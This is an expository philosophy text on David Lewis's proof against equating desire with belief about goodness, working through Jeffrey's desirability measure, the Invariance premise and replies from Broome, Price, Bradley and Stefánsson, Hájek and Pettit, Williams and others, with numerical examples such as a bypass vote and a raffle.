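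Lewis takes his measure of desire from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey's V(A), the *desirability* of A, measures how welcome the news that A is true would be. We calculate it much like an expected utility, by averaging the desirabilities of the different ways in which A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A:

V(A) = Σ V(A and S) × P(S | A)

Each S is one of a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, and P(S | A) is the credence in S on the supposition that A is true.

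Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, give an example with two boxes. The first contains $100 if a coin that has already been tossed landed heads, and nothing if it landed tails. The second contains $80. One of the boxes is yours, but you do not know which. If each dollar counts as one unit of value, the desirability of getting the first box is (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 50, and that of getting the second is 80. Getting the second box would be better news, even if the coin in fact landed heads and the first box is worth more.

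The weights are probabilities *given A* because A may itself be evidence. Suppose the person handing out the boxes knows how the coin landed and tends to keep the money. If you get the first box, it is probably empty. If your credence in heads given that you get the first box is 0.2, the desirability of getting it falls to 20.

Lewis did not think people should use Jeffrey's measure to choose what to do. An action might be an effective means to your ends but also a sign of a dreadful misfortune that you cannot prevent. Lewis thought you should perform the action, even though you would not welcome the news that you were going to. He used the measure because he was concerned with what people desire rather than what they should choose. Collins thinks ordinary talk about desire does not clearly support this distinction.

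### Learning that something is true

The proof also needs a rule for changing credences. *Conditionalization* is the rule that, on learning E and nothing more, a person's new credence in any proposition X should be the old credence in X given E:

P(X | E) = P(X and E) ÷ P(E)

If you learn that a fair die has landed on an even number, your credences in 1, 3 and 5 fall to 0, and your credences in 2, 4 and 6 rise from 1/6 to 1/3. Your credences in the remaining possibilities keep the same ratios to one another. Lewis defended this rule, called conditionalization, in *Why Conditionalize* with an argument about the prices at which a person should buy and sell bets before and after receiving evidence. His argument concerns a highly idealized subject who is never mistaken about what the evidence is.

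The remaining premise is *Invariance*, that learning A does not change how desirable A is. If V with a subscript A stands for a person's desirabilities after learning A, then:

V<sub>A</sub>(A) = V(A)

For example, if someone tells you that the first box is yours, and this is no evidence about the coin, the box is still equally likely to contain $100 or nothing, so the desirability of its being yours is still 50.

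Jeffrey's formula suggests a general argument for Invariance. V(A) is an average over the ways A could be true. Learning A eliminates only possibilities in which A is false, which never contributed to that average, and it leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. So if the value of each completely specific possibility stays the same, V(A) does too. In 1988 Lewis assumed Invariance only for completely specific possibilities. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson reject both versions, because something you already know is no longer news.

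### The proof of 1996

Let G be the proposition that A is good. The first half of the proof has four steps:

1. V(A) = P(G), by the equation.
2. V<sub>A</sub>(A) = P(G | A). The equation is supposed to hold for a rational person whatever that person learns, so it must still hold after the person learns A. By conditionalization, the person's credence in G is then P(G | A).
3. V<sub>A</sub>(A) = V(A), by Invariance.
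4. So P(G | A) = P(G).

The last line means that A and G are *probabilistically independent*, so learning A does not change the person's credence that A is good. This may be harmless in a single case. For example, whether the council builds a bypass may be no evidence about whether a bypass would be good. But independence has to hold whatever else a rational person might learn, and the second half of the proof shows that it does not.

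Suppose that the council has voted on the bypass and that a panel, which Ruth trusts completely, has worked out whether a bypass would be good. Each answer is in a sealed envelope. Ruth's credence is 1/2 that the council's answer is yes and 1/2 that the panel's is, and she regards the two as independent. A clerk who has read both tells her that at least one of them is a yes. This rules out the last of four possibilities and leaves the other three equally likely:

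| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The council will build the bypass, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council will build it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council will not build it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council will not build it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Ruth's credence that the bypass would be good is now 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Her credence that it would be good *given that the council will build it* is 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2, as before, so the two propositions are no longer independent.

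If she now opens the council's envelope and finds a yes, her credence that the bypass would be good will drop from 2/3 to 1/2, because the council's yes is enough to explain what the clerk said. The equation then requires her desire for the bypass to drop to 1/2 too, merely because she has learned that she is going to get it, which violates Invariance.

So a rational person cannot satisfy the equation, Invariance and conditionalization together. Lewis gives up the equation. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, thinks the proof fails for a different reason, but agrees that it would be reasonable to give up the equation before conditionalization.

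Using 1/2 makes the sums easy, but the proof works for any two independent propositions about which Ruth is uncertain. Requiring only that desire and belief about goodness *roughly* agree doesn't help either. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.01 in each yes. The chance of at least one yes is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199. When the clerk speaks, her credence that the bypass would be good rises to 0.01 ÷ 0.0199, or just over 0.5, while her credence that it would be good given that the council builds it stays at 0.01. Hájek and Pettit observe that such gaps can be large and can open in either direction, so the proposal would still fail if near-equality or proportionality replaced equality.

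Russell and Hawthorne reach an equally strange result with a slightly different argument. If Ruth learns "A or B", for any B, she eliminates only possibilities in which A is false. By the averaging argument, V(A) stays the same, so the equation requires her credence that A is good to stay the same too. But if B is the proposition that A is good, learning "A or B" raises her credence that A is good, unless she was already certain of the disjunction. The equation therefore implies that a rational person who gives both A and its goodness some credence is certain that A is true if it is not good. Ruth, for example, would have to be certain that the council will build the bypass if it is a bad idea.

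Smith had also tried to separate desires from beliefs by how they respond to evidence, but he compared a belief and a desire with the *same* content. Lewis's argument targets a more plausible rival view, because it compares a desire for the bypass with a belief that the bypass would be *good*. The clerk's remark changes the belief but, if Jeffrey's measure is right, not the desire.

### People who could satisfy the equation

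The proof does not apply to people who lack the relevant doubts. If Ruth were certain that the council would build the bypass, or certain that it would be good, she would learn nothing from the clerk's remark. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) argue in *Desire-as-belief implies opinionation or indifference* that desire can equal belief about goodness only for people who are *opinionated*, meaning they have no doubt about anything, or *indifferent*, meaning they do not want any one thing more than another.

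Ruth can still meet both conditions if she is certain about what is good but unsure what will happen. Suppose she thinks the council is equally likely to build a bypass, build a tramline or do nothing. She is certain that the tramline would be good and that doing nothing would not, so their desirabilities are 1 and 0. The proposition that the council will either build the tramline or do nothing then has the average desirability, 1/2, so the equation requires her to have a credence of 1/2 that this proposition is good. She is also unsure whether it is true, since the council may build the bypass, so she has both of the doubts that the proof requires about this proposition.

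When three or more possibilities are open, an agent can avoid this result only by valuing them all equally. A theory of rational desire is of little use if it covers only people who have settled nearly every question or who do not care about the answers. Bradley and Stefánsson note that this result, too, depends on Invariance.

### The 1988 proof and versions without numbers

Lewis's original proof used a more general rule of learning, *Jeffrey conditionalization*, which also applies when people do not become certain of what they learn. In Jeffrey's example, seeing a cloth by candlelight may change your credences about its colour without making you sure of it. The rule takes a weighted average of your old conditional credences. If your credence in E becomes *x*, your new credence in X is *x* times your old credence in X given E, plus (1 − *x*) times your old credence in X given that E is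 false.

Suppose that the clerk mumbles, and Ruth is not sure that she heard correctly. Her credence that at least one answer is a yes changes from 3/4 to *x*. Her credence that the bypass would be good becomes *x* × 2/3, which is proportional to *x*. But desirability is an average over only those possibilities in which the council builds the bypass, so to calculate it we divide by the probability that it does. If a good bypass has a value of 1 and a bad one 0, the desirability of the bypass is (*x*/3) ÷ (2*x*/3), which is 1/2 whatever *x* is. The two quantities are equal only when *x* is 3/4, her original credence. If she becomes 90 per cent sure that at least one answer is a yes, her credence that the bypass would be good is 0.6, but its desirability is still 0.5.

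Lewis's general argument has the same form. The credence changes as a linear function and the desirability as a quotient of linear functions, so apart from trivial cases, some change in the evidence will make them unequal. Byrne and Hájek (1997) point out in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that this proof assumes Jeffrey conditionalization is a rational way to change one's mind. Lewis's 1996 proof assumes only ordinary conditionalization, and he came to regard the earlier one as "needlessly complicated".

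According to Bradley and Stefánsson, Collins (1988) showed in *Belief, Desire, and Revision* that a qualitative version of the thesis also conflicts with plausible constraints on how people should revise their beliefs. This version does without degrees, so its conflict can't come from putting desires and credences on one numerical scale.

Russell and Hawthorne raise a similar problem for the seemingly obvious principle that if you learn that A is better than B, you should then want A more than B. Suppose you learn that you will receive a million dollars, that you will have a pleasant lunch, and that the first is better than the second. You are now certain of both, so you get both the money and the lunch in every possibility that remains. Jeffrey's measure therefore averages over the same possibilities for each, and assigns them equal desirability. The proof assumes only that the order in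 which you learn things makes no difference, and that learning something twice has the same effect as learning it once.

This last result does not make it plausible that a rational person stops caring more about the money than the lunch. It may instead be a reason to doubt that Jeffrey's V measures what we ordinarily mean by desire once people know what they will get. If so, Lewis's proof is also open to question, since it too depends on what happens to V(A) when a person learns A.

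### What would follow if the proof were sound

Lewis claimed to defend the Humean view only against "one sort of opponent", but others have drawn much larger conclusions from his argument. Campbell reports that Ruth Weintraub takes it to entail subjectivism about ethics, and that Graham Oddie calls it a massive problem for realism about value. Bradley and Stefánsson explain Oddie's worry: an ideal person would surely want things to the extent that she believed them good, but if Lewis is right, a person whose desires match her moral beliefs in this way cannot be fully rational.

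But the proof does not assume that goodness is objective. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it would still work if we replaced "A is good" with "A would satisfy this person's considered desires". A rational person then could not want things to the extent that she expected them to satisfy her considered desires, which a subjectivist should find just as unwelcome. Humeans could also accept the equation of desire with belief about goodness. Smith allowed that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together, provided that they remain distinct states. If the proof is sound, it rules out one precise form of that requirement for both Humeans and their opponents.

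The proof would not rule out every requirement of this kind. Hájek and Pettit stress that Lewis treats "A is good" as a single proposition that is the same for every person and stays the same whatever anyone learns, and some theories of value deny this. Collins has a more general doubt that the proof could vindicate Hume, because it does not seem to him that the logic of belief and desire could settle in advance whether reason alone can move people to act. This doubt does not identify a false premise, but it is a reason to examine the premises closely.

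Even a sound proof would not settle whether desires can be correct or incorrect. The equation relates a desire to a belief about goodness, but by Hazlett's standard a desire is correct exactly when its object is good, whatever the person believes. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.9 that the bypass would be good and wants it to degree 0.9, but it would in fact be a disaster. She satisfies the equation, yet her desire is incorrect by Hazlett's standard. So a proof that no rational person can always satisfy the equation does not refute Hazlett.

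Someone who accepts Hazlett's standard has a separate reason to reject the equation. Russell and Hawthorne imagine a box that very probably contains something only just worth having, such as a pair of socks, but may contain a deadly python. Getting the box would very likely be good, but it would be foolish to want it much. Ruth's afternoon at home raises the same difficulty without any risk. On the scale where a dry picnic is 1 and a wet one is 0, staying at home is worth 0.5 to her whatever the weather. If the equation held, she would have to be unsure whether staying at home would be good, but she may be quite sure that it would be moderately good.

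## Replies to Lewis's proof

Allowing goodness to come in degrees would accommodate Ruth's moderately good afternoon at home, but it would not by itself avoid the proof. In 1988 Lewis extended the proof to cover the claim that a person's desire for A equals the average of the degrees of goodness that A might have, weighted by credence, so his critics must reject some other step.

### Desire as expected goodness

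Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, dropped the goodness of A from the equation and replaced it with the goodness of the whole world. Let G<sub>i</sub> be the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*. A rational person then wants A to a degree equal to the expected goodness of the world given A:

V(A) = Σ *i* × P(G<sub>i</sub> | A)

Suppose that your credence is 0.99 that the box contains socks and 0.01 that it contains a python, and that the world is good to degree 1 if you get the socks and −1,000 if you get the python. By Lewis's equation, you should want the box to degree 0.99, because you are 99 per cent sure that getting it would be good. Its expected goodness is (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −1,000) = −9.01, so by Broome's rule you should want to avoid it. The rule also works for Ruth's afternoon at home, which has an expected goodness of 0.5 although she has no doubt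 about how good it would be.

Lewis's proof does not affect Broome's rule. If a good bypass would make the world good to degree 1 and a bad one would make it good to degree 0, the clerk's remark raises Ruth's credence that a bypass would be good from 1/2 to 2/3 but leaves the expected goodness of a bypass at 1/2. Broome's rule does not require that credence to match the expected goodness.

In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Broome's rule is Jeffrey's formula with the possibilities sorted by goodness, so anyone who accepts the formula and believes in degrees of goodness already accepts the rule. But under the rule, no single belief about A need be as strong as the desire for A. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks the rule is enough if only judgments about complete outcomes have to motivate people. It is natural, though,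 to want judgments about particular acts to motivate people too. A man may give money to charity because he believes that giving it would be good, and Broome's rule does not tie his desire to that belief.

Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept the rule. In a passage that Bradley and Stefánsson quote, he says they disagree about what ultimately makes one world better than another. Humeans think it must be people's desires, and their opponents deny this. One could even read G<sub>i</sub> as the proposition that *my desires are satisfied* to degree *i*. Subjectivists can therefore accept Broome's rule too, as they could Lewis's equation.

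In *Doing What Is Best*, Christian Piller makes the stronger claim that the proof, if it worked, would refute every plausible theory of practical reason. An egoist thinks people should want whatever they believe is best for themselves, and a decision theorist thinks they should want whatever they believe has the highest expected utility. On either theory, a belief rationally requires a desire. Deliberation would be pointless if someone could conclude that an option was best and rationally have no wish to take it. This seems right, but deliberation requires only that a person most want the option she judges best, while Lewis's equation also fixes how strong the desire must be. Piller's worry applies better to the versions of the proof that don't use numbers.

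Broome's rule allows more kinds of mistaken desire if how good a world is does not depend on the person. Ruth could then follow the rule perfectly and still want the wrong things because she has false beliefs about value. She could also have true beliefs about value but be wrong about the weather, as she was when she wanted a picnic to degree 0.8 and it turned out to be worth nothing. If her own desires determine how good a world is, she can make only the second kind of error.

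### Other ways of stating the equation

Campbell lists Broome, Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal among the critics who say that Lewis chose an implausible version of the anti-Humean view and that better versions escape his proof. Campbell objects that this reply might comfort opponents of Hume but would not help people who think the proof threatens objective value. These critics do at least have to supply a better equation.

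Huw Price supplied one in 1989. In his example, which Piller discusses, he is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha and cares only about money. Her death next year would be good exactly if there is no recession, since only then would she leave a fortune. But she would hate to die in a falling market, and would try to hang on through one. Suppose that he thinks a recession is as likely as not, and that she has a 1/4 chance of dying if there is one and a 3/4 chance otherwise. His credence that her death would be good is 1/2. But her death would itself be evidence that there was no recession, and would raise his credence in a fortune to 3/4. The desirability of her death is therefore 3/4 on Jeffrey's formula, and Lewis's equation gives the wrong result. Price proposed this one instead:

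V(A) = P(A is good | A)

Lewis replied that this was "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". As Campbell reconstructs the reply, Price's equation amounts to the view that there is one objective good, the same for everyone, and that every rational person wants A to the extent that A makes this good likely. Rational people with the same evidence and the same initial credences could not then differ in what they ultimately wanted. Lewis did not try to refute this view, and Campbell suggests that he thought it too extreme to be a serious threat. The proof therefore leaves open the strongest form of anti-Humeanism, the one on which desires can most clearly be mistaken, since anyone who ultimately wanted something other than this good would be wrong.

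Piller objects to Price's equation by imagining people who believe that this is the best of all possible worlds, in which all and only good things happen. Even when they are unsure whether A will happen, they are sure that it will be good if it does. Price's equation implies that they should want A to degree 1 and not-A to degree 1. Piller thinks they would then contradict themselves by treating both as good. But perhaps such people should not mind which happens, since they are certain that whatever happens will be for the best. Equal desires for A and not-A express this quite well.

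Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep Lewis's equation but restrict what it covers. They describe each possible world as a pair consisting of its plain facts and its facts about value. Someone who does not know which moral theory is true may regard any pairing as possible. If her credences about plain facts are independent of her credences about value, learning a plain fact never changes her mind on a purely evaluative question. The equation and Invariance can then both hold. The clerk's remark is no longer a counterexample, because "the council will build the bypass or it would be good" is not a plain fact.

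This restriction excludes most of what people want. Whether a picnic would be good depends on the weather as well as on what is valuable, so it is not a purely evaluative question. Bradley and List think that the least objectionable version of the equation applies only to complete descriptions of the plain facts. In other cases, they argue, A can be evidence about whether A is good, so it is unsurprising if learning A changes how much a person wants it. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

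The Aunt Agatha case is a difficulty for this last step. Her death is evidence that her death is good, but Jeffrey's formula already takes that evidence into account, so the desirability of her death is 3/4 both before and after her nephew hears of it. Bradley and List need a reason to think that the values of the underlying possibilities change too. Their example is someone who is good at the high jump and bad at sprinting, and so would like athletic excellence to depend mainly on the high jump. If she learns that she is going to sprint well, she may start to hope that it depends on sprinting. That change is believable, but her desire is about which standard of excellence is true, and few desires are about that kind of question.

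### Wanting what one already has

Bradley and Stefánsson have a more general argument against Invariance. Jeffrey measured desirability from a neutral point, the value of a *tautology* (a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it will not"). A tautology is never news, so it is neither welcome nor unwelcome, whatever else a person learns.

Consider Ruth's raffle. "Ruth wins the bicycle or she does not" is a tautology, so by Jeffrey's formula the desirabilities of winning and losing, weighted by her credences, must average out at the neutral point:

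V(win) × P(win) + V(lose) × P(lose) = 0

Suppose that winning is always 2 units more desirable than losing. While her credence in winning is 0.5, the desirabilities must be 1 and −1. Then one of the organisers winks at her, and her credence goes up to 0.9. The desirabilities must now be 0.2 and −1.8, since (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × −1.8) = 0. As she approaches certainty, the desirability of winning approaches 0, and when she has the bicycle it is 0. So learning that something is true changes how desirable it is, and Invariance is false.

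Bradley and Stefánsson find this result plausible in its own right. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will won't excite you very much, although the opposite news would devastate you. Economists often measure how much people want something by what they would give up to get it, and nobody would give up much for something she knows she already has. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates says that everyone who desires something desires what he does not have.

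Lewis defended Invariance by considering completely specific possibilities. He argued that such a possibility includes an answer to every question about what is good, so in valuing it we follow that answer and do not consult our own opinions. Lewis says that if pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer terribly for ever, this would be good. His belief that pain is not good makes him think the possibility extremely unlikely, but it does not lower its value.

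Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a possibility this specific would also have to settle whether it would be good for it to be actual. Someone can accept that there are facts about whether rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that there are facts about whether it would be good for rain to be good, let alone that there is a possibility that settles whether it would itself be good.

To a large extent, though, Lewis and his critics are measuring different things. If we fix the value of losing at 0 for Ruth and the value of winning at 2, the raffle as a whole is worth 1 to her while she thinks her chances are even, and 1.8 after the wink. Jeffrey's figures of 1 and 0.2 measure how much more winning is worth than what she currently expects. On the fixed scale, winning is worth 2 whatever she learns, so Invariance holds. One can keep Lewis's premise by letting the value of the tautology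 vary in this way, an option Bradley and Stefánsson mention but set aside as non-standard.

The choice of scale matters because, on the moving scale, Ruth's desire to win drops to the neutral value when she learns that she has won. If her desire must match her belief about how good winning is, as the equation requires, then that belief must drop too. This is odd, because she has learned nothing bad about bicycles.

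Bradley and Stefánsson accept this consequence and explain it by saying that propositions about degrees of goodness change their content. Before the wink, the worlds in which Ruth wins belong to the proposition that the world is good to degree 1, and afterwards they belong to the proposition that it is good to degree 0.2. Similarly, the description "warmer than yesterday" applies to different temperatures on different days. Bradley and Stefánsson need a change like this because Jeffrey's theory, as they interpret it, would otherwise contradict itself. It implies both that desire equals expected goodness and that desire for A falls to neutral when A becomes certain. But learning A does not change any credence that is already conditional on A, so the expected goodness of A could not fall if the propositions G<sub>i</sub> kept the same content.

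They add that the *order* of worlds from better to worse need not change, and that it may be entirely objective. Their account therefore allows for mistaken desires, since a person can rank worlds in the wrong order. But it gives no single correct strength for Ruth's desire to win, because the correct strength depends on how likely she thinks she is to win.

### Two friends in the water

Rejecting Invariance does not save Lewis's original equation, which Bradley and Stefánsson refute with a separate example. Ann and Bob, whom you care about equally, have fallen overboard and will drown unless somebody saves them. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so the equation puts the desirability of saving her close to 1. But saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one, so your credence that saving both would be good would have to be almost 2, which is impossible.

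If saving both Ann and Bob is twice as desirable as saving Ann alone, the equation requires you to be twice as sure that saving both would be good. You could then be at most 50 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, the limit for each would be one in six. If you were instead 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be, the equation would make saving both only slightly more desirable than saving her alone. But anyone who had pulled Ann out would go to great trouble and risk to save Bob.

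"Twice as desirable" is meaningful here because Lewis's equation fixes the zero point by assigning 0 to what is certainly not good. Saving both is then twice as desirable as saving Ann if you are indifferent between saving her for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. This indifference is reasonable, so rationality cannot require the equation to hold.

The example works because the equation allows only two levels of goodness. With more levels, you can be nearly certain that saving Ann would be good to one degree and that saving both would be much better. Humeans and their opponents can both accept this refutation, since it depends on how the equation represents goodness and not on any difference between belief and desire.

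### Goodness that depends on the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but think it has a loophole. The proof concerns Ruth's credence in a single proposition as she learns new things. But just as "it is raining here" expresses one proposition in Leeds and another in Lisbon, "a bypass would be good" might express different propositions as Ruth's state of mind changes. When the clerk speaks, Ruth's credence in the old proposition rises to 2/3, but her desire now has to match her credence in the new one, which may still be 1/2.

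Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. If the proposition can be different for each state of mind, we need only find one that the person happens to believe to the same degree as they desire the thing in question. When Ruth wants the bypass to degree 1/2, the proposition that a fair coin will land heads would do, but nobody would say that it means the bypass is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that a reply can be easy and still succeed. More helpfully, they point to ethical theories that explain why the proposition would change with the person's state of mind. On the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, to call something good is to say that one approves of it. On James Dreier's view, it is to say that the thing meets certain standards, which may be the speaker's own.

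The usual objection is that people could then hardly disagree about what is good. If Ruth reports her approval of the bypass and her neighbour reports his disapproval, both may be telling the truth. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds take such a difference as a sign that somebody has gone wrong, and so still have something to argue about.

They also apply the idea to the word "right". Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected consequences, and expectations depend on somebody's credences. If these are the credences of the person acting, the content of "planning a picnic is right for Ruth" changes whenever her credences do. Hájek and Pettit think that people who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences can take a similar view. Someone determined not to harm anyone still has to consider how likely each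 option is to cause harm.

These theories differ a good deal in how far a desire could be wrong. If "good" means that Ruth approves, she could go wrong only by misjudging her own approval. She can also be mistaken about the thing itself if "good" means that it accords with her standards. For example, if she thinks an afternoon is good when everyone enjoys it, a picnic in the rain fails that standard, however much she approved of the plan on Friday. But the theory gives no grounds for criticizing the standard itself, even if it is cruel or silly.

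On the version about rightness, the rain does not show that Ruth was wrong to want the picnic, because wanting it was right relative to a credence of 0.8 in a dry day. But the goodness whose expectation she calculates may be the same for everyone, and if so, she can be wrong about how good an outcome is. Hájek and Pettit reject the more extreme version, on which whatever maximizes goodness *according to the agent* is right, for much the same reason. They say that on most accounts people can be mistaken about what is good.

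Graham Oddie and Piller reach related conclusions from the example of Aunt Agatha. Before hearing any news, her nephew is certain that the expected goodness of her death is 3/4. When he learns that she has died in a recession, he becomes certain that its goodness is 0. Conditionalization can never reduce a certainty, so something must be wrong, and Oddie blames conditionalization. He compares beliefs about value to the belief that it is raining, which someone can rightly reject with certainty on Monday and accept with certainty on Tuesday.

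Piller keeps conditionalization and says that what the belief is about has changed. If Ruth is certain that her own credence in rain is 0.5, and then hears a forecast and becomes certain that it is 0.8, she was not mistaken before, because her credence itself has changed. Piller holds that degrees of goodness are expectations and so can change in the same way. This solves the puzzle about certainty, but it makes Lewis's equation rather empty. As Piller himself says, the equation then adds only a requirement that people be reflective, in the sense that if they are certain how much they want something, they do want it that much. Even someone who prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger could easily meet this requirement.

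### Measuring desire by what would happen

Lewis measured how much someone desires A by how good the news that A is true would be, although he thought people should choose actions by what they cause. Byrne and Hájek argue that an opponent of Hume can escape the proof by using a causal measure for desire as well. Jeffrey's formula weights outcomes by their probability given A, while the causal measure weights them by how likely they would be if A *were* true. These probabilities can differ. For example, if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived.

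Invariance fails on the causal measure even if the neutral point stays fixed. In *Newcomb's problem*, you may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor with 99 per cent accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose you are undecided and think it equally likely that the million is there or not. Taking both boxes cannot affect whether the million is there, so the causal value of taking both is $500,000 + $1,000 = $501,000. If you then learn that you will take both, your credence that the million is there falls to 0.01, and the causal value of taking both falls to $11,000.

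Byrne and Hájek also think it strange to separate what is desirable from what is worth choosing, because you could then want something to happen, all things considered, have it entirely in your power, and still be rational in preventing it. Williams agrees that this is odd but sees a difficulty with keeping the two together. Suppose you wake up the day after facing Newcomb's problem and have forgotten what you chose. If you care only about money, you will probably hope that you took only the closed box, as Lewis's measure implies.

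Williams then argues that using the causal measure does not easily avoid Lewis's result, because one can rebuild the proof for most versions of that measure. Instead of having a person learn A, as Lewis did, Williams replaces her credences with those she has on the supposition that A were true. Making the same supposition again has no further effect, so the causal value of A stays the same. By the equation, her credence that A is good must then be the same with the supposition as without it.

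The consequences depend on how one defines the supposition. One popular definition uses objective chances, so that for someone who knows the chances, the credence in X on the supposition of A is the chance of X given A. The equation then implies that the chance that A is good always equals the chance that A is good given A. But chances obey the same laws as credences, so if the chances could change in the way that Ruth's credences changed after the clerk's remark, these two chances would also stop being equal. This argument also assumes that goodness can be a matter of chance in this way. A second definition uses hypotheses about what depends causally on what. For someone who is certain which hypothesis is true, supposing A amounts to conditionalizing on A, and Lewis's own proof applies. Both arguments concern people with unusual knowledge, but such cases are enough to refute the equation,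 since it covers every rational person.

The only version that avoids Lewis's proof identifies the credence in X on the supposition of A with the credence in the conditional "if A were true, X would be true". If we also read "A is good" as "if A were true, things would be good", supposing A does not change the credence in this second conditional, so the equation can still hold.

Williams thinks this version gives terrible advice. Suppose a devil offers you a game in which a coin is tossed a great many times. If every toss lands heads, you go to hell. Otherwise you get two Smarties, and if you refuse to play you get one. On some theories of conditionals, including one that Williams has defended, it is true that if you tossed the coin that many times, it would not land heads every time. The measure then gives no weight to hell and recommends playing for the extra Smartie. A measure that weights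 the outcomes by their chances sensibly recommends refusing, but Williams's version of Lewis's proof applies to it.

Byrne and Hájek prove a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result and mention two other replies to his proof. An opponent of Hume could say that the proof applies only to absurdly idealized agents, or that decision theory cannot express the anti-Humean view. The first reply doesn't help Oddie much, because he wanted the equation to describe an ideal person. The second protects the view from the proof but gives up the precision that made the equation worth discussing.

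Williams would rather question the assumption that a person can learn any proposition and nothing more. Perhaps nobody can learn only A and keep all her opinions about what is good unchanged. This may be true of many discoveries, but it is hard to see why Ruth could not learn what the clerk tells her. If she could not, defenders of the equation need a rule for what a person can learn, and the rule must do more than exclude whatever causes trouble for the equation.

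### Is "A is good" an ordinary proposition?

Campbell accepts Invariance and still thinks the proof unsound. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that this would be good, so by Lewis's equation H has a desirability of 1, and not-H has a desirability of 0. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of a tautology is then P(H). Now suppose that Ruth learns A. A tautology and A are true in all the possibilities she has left, so they are equally desirable, and the desirability of A is P(H | A). By Invariance it was the same before she learned A. Putting this together with Lewis's equation gives:

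P(A is good) = P(H | A)

Campbell infers that Ruth's credence that a bypass would be good is really a credence conditional on the council building it. Lewis treated "the bypass would be good" and "the council will build it" as separate propositions that could be true or false in any combination. If her credence in the first is already conditional on the second, conditionalizing on the second again makes no difference, so the independence that Lewis thought impossible to maintain would hold automatically.

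H has to mean that things are good on the whole. If it meant only that something good happens, it would be almost certain whatever else was true, and breaking a leg would almost certainly be good. On the first reading, Campbell's result is close to Broome's rule with only two degrees of goodness.

No fixed proposition can behave as the result requires. As in Lewis's proof, the clerk's remark raises Ruth's credence that the bypass would be good but does not change her credence in H given that the council builds it. Lewis argued similarly in 1976 that no proposition can always have a credence equal to a given conditional credence. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, this is why Broome refused to equate the credence that A is good to some degree with the credence that the world is good to that degree given A. They think the two can be equated if the content of "A is good" can shift.

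Campbell anticipates this objection and replies that it would be a different argument from Lewis's, and that philosophers dispute the 1976 result. The first reply does not help the equation, because if the equation implies that an impossible kind of proposition exists, it is false whichever argument we use to show this. Anyone who wants to keep Campbell's result has to accept that "A is good" does not express an ordinary proposition with a fixed content.

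Campbell also lets H vary from one rational person to another, so that two people with the same beliefs can want different things. He thinks Lewis intended this, whereas Hájek and Pettit read Lewis as keeping the proposition that A is good the same for everyone. If H does vary, Ruth can be wrong about whether a bypass would bring about what counts as good for her, but neither she nor the man who cares only about his finger can be wrong about what counts as good for them.

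## Measuring how close desires come to actual value

Lewis's equation compares the strength of a desire with the strength of a belief. Someone can satisfy it and still want something disastrous, because the belief may be false. A more direct test is to compare the desire with how good things would in fact be if its object came about. In 2022 Andrew Bacon defined the *actual value* of an action in roughly this way, and Williams extended the definition to all propositions. The actual value of *p* is the utility of the world that would have obtained if *p* had been true.

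Suppose Ruth can pay $1 for a bet that pays $6 if a fair coin lands heads, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility. The actual value of taking the bet is 5 if the coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. Her credence in heads is 0.5, so the bet's expected value is (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × −1) = 2, although neither outcome would leave her exactly $2 better off. The bet has an actual value even if she turns it down. If the coin lands heads, that value is still 5, because she would have gained $5 by taking the bet.

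In symbols, the definition is:

v<sub>p</sub>(@) = M(f(p, @))

Here @ is the actual world and f(p, @) is the world that would have been actual if *p* had been true. M assigns each complete possible world a number that measures how much the person wants it in itself. Williams calls M the person's *sensibility* and assumes that people's intrinsic desires are definite enough to determine these numbers.

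He then proposes that an instrumental desire is correct, or *perfectly apt*, when its strength equals the actual value of its object. Its *inaptness* is the square of the difference between the two. To score several desires together, we add up their inaptness. On Friday Ruth wanted the picnic with strength 8, and it turned out to be worth 0, so her desire had an inaptness of 64. She wanted an afternoon at home with strength 5, and its actual value was 5, so that desire was perfectly apt.

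Whether a desire is apt doesn't depend on whether it is satisfied. Ruth's desire for a picnic would have been just as inapt if her friends had cancelled, since a picnic in the rain would still have been worth nothing to her. On this proposal, the desire is telic towards the picnic, but its strength is supposed to match how much the picnic would be worth to her.

A follower of Hume will say that the mistake was in Ruth's credence about the weather. But a desire can be apt even when the beliefs behind it are false. Suppose Ruth is certain that the coin will land tails and, having misread the betting slip, thinks that the bet pays on tails. She wants the bet to degree 5. In fact the bet pays on heads and the coin lands heads, so the bet is worth exactly 5. Her two errors cancel out, so her desire is apt despite her false beliefs. Aptness therefore cannot just be the accuracy of those beliefs,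 though a Humean may still doubt that falling short of aptness is a *mistake*.

### Two bets on one coin

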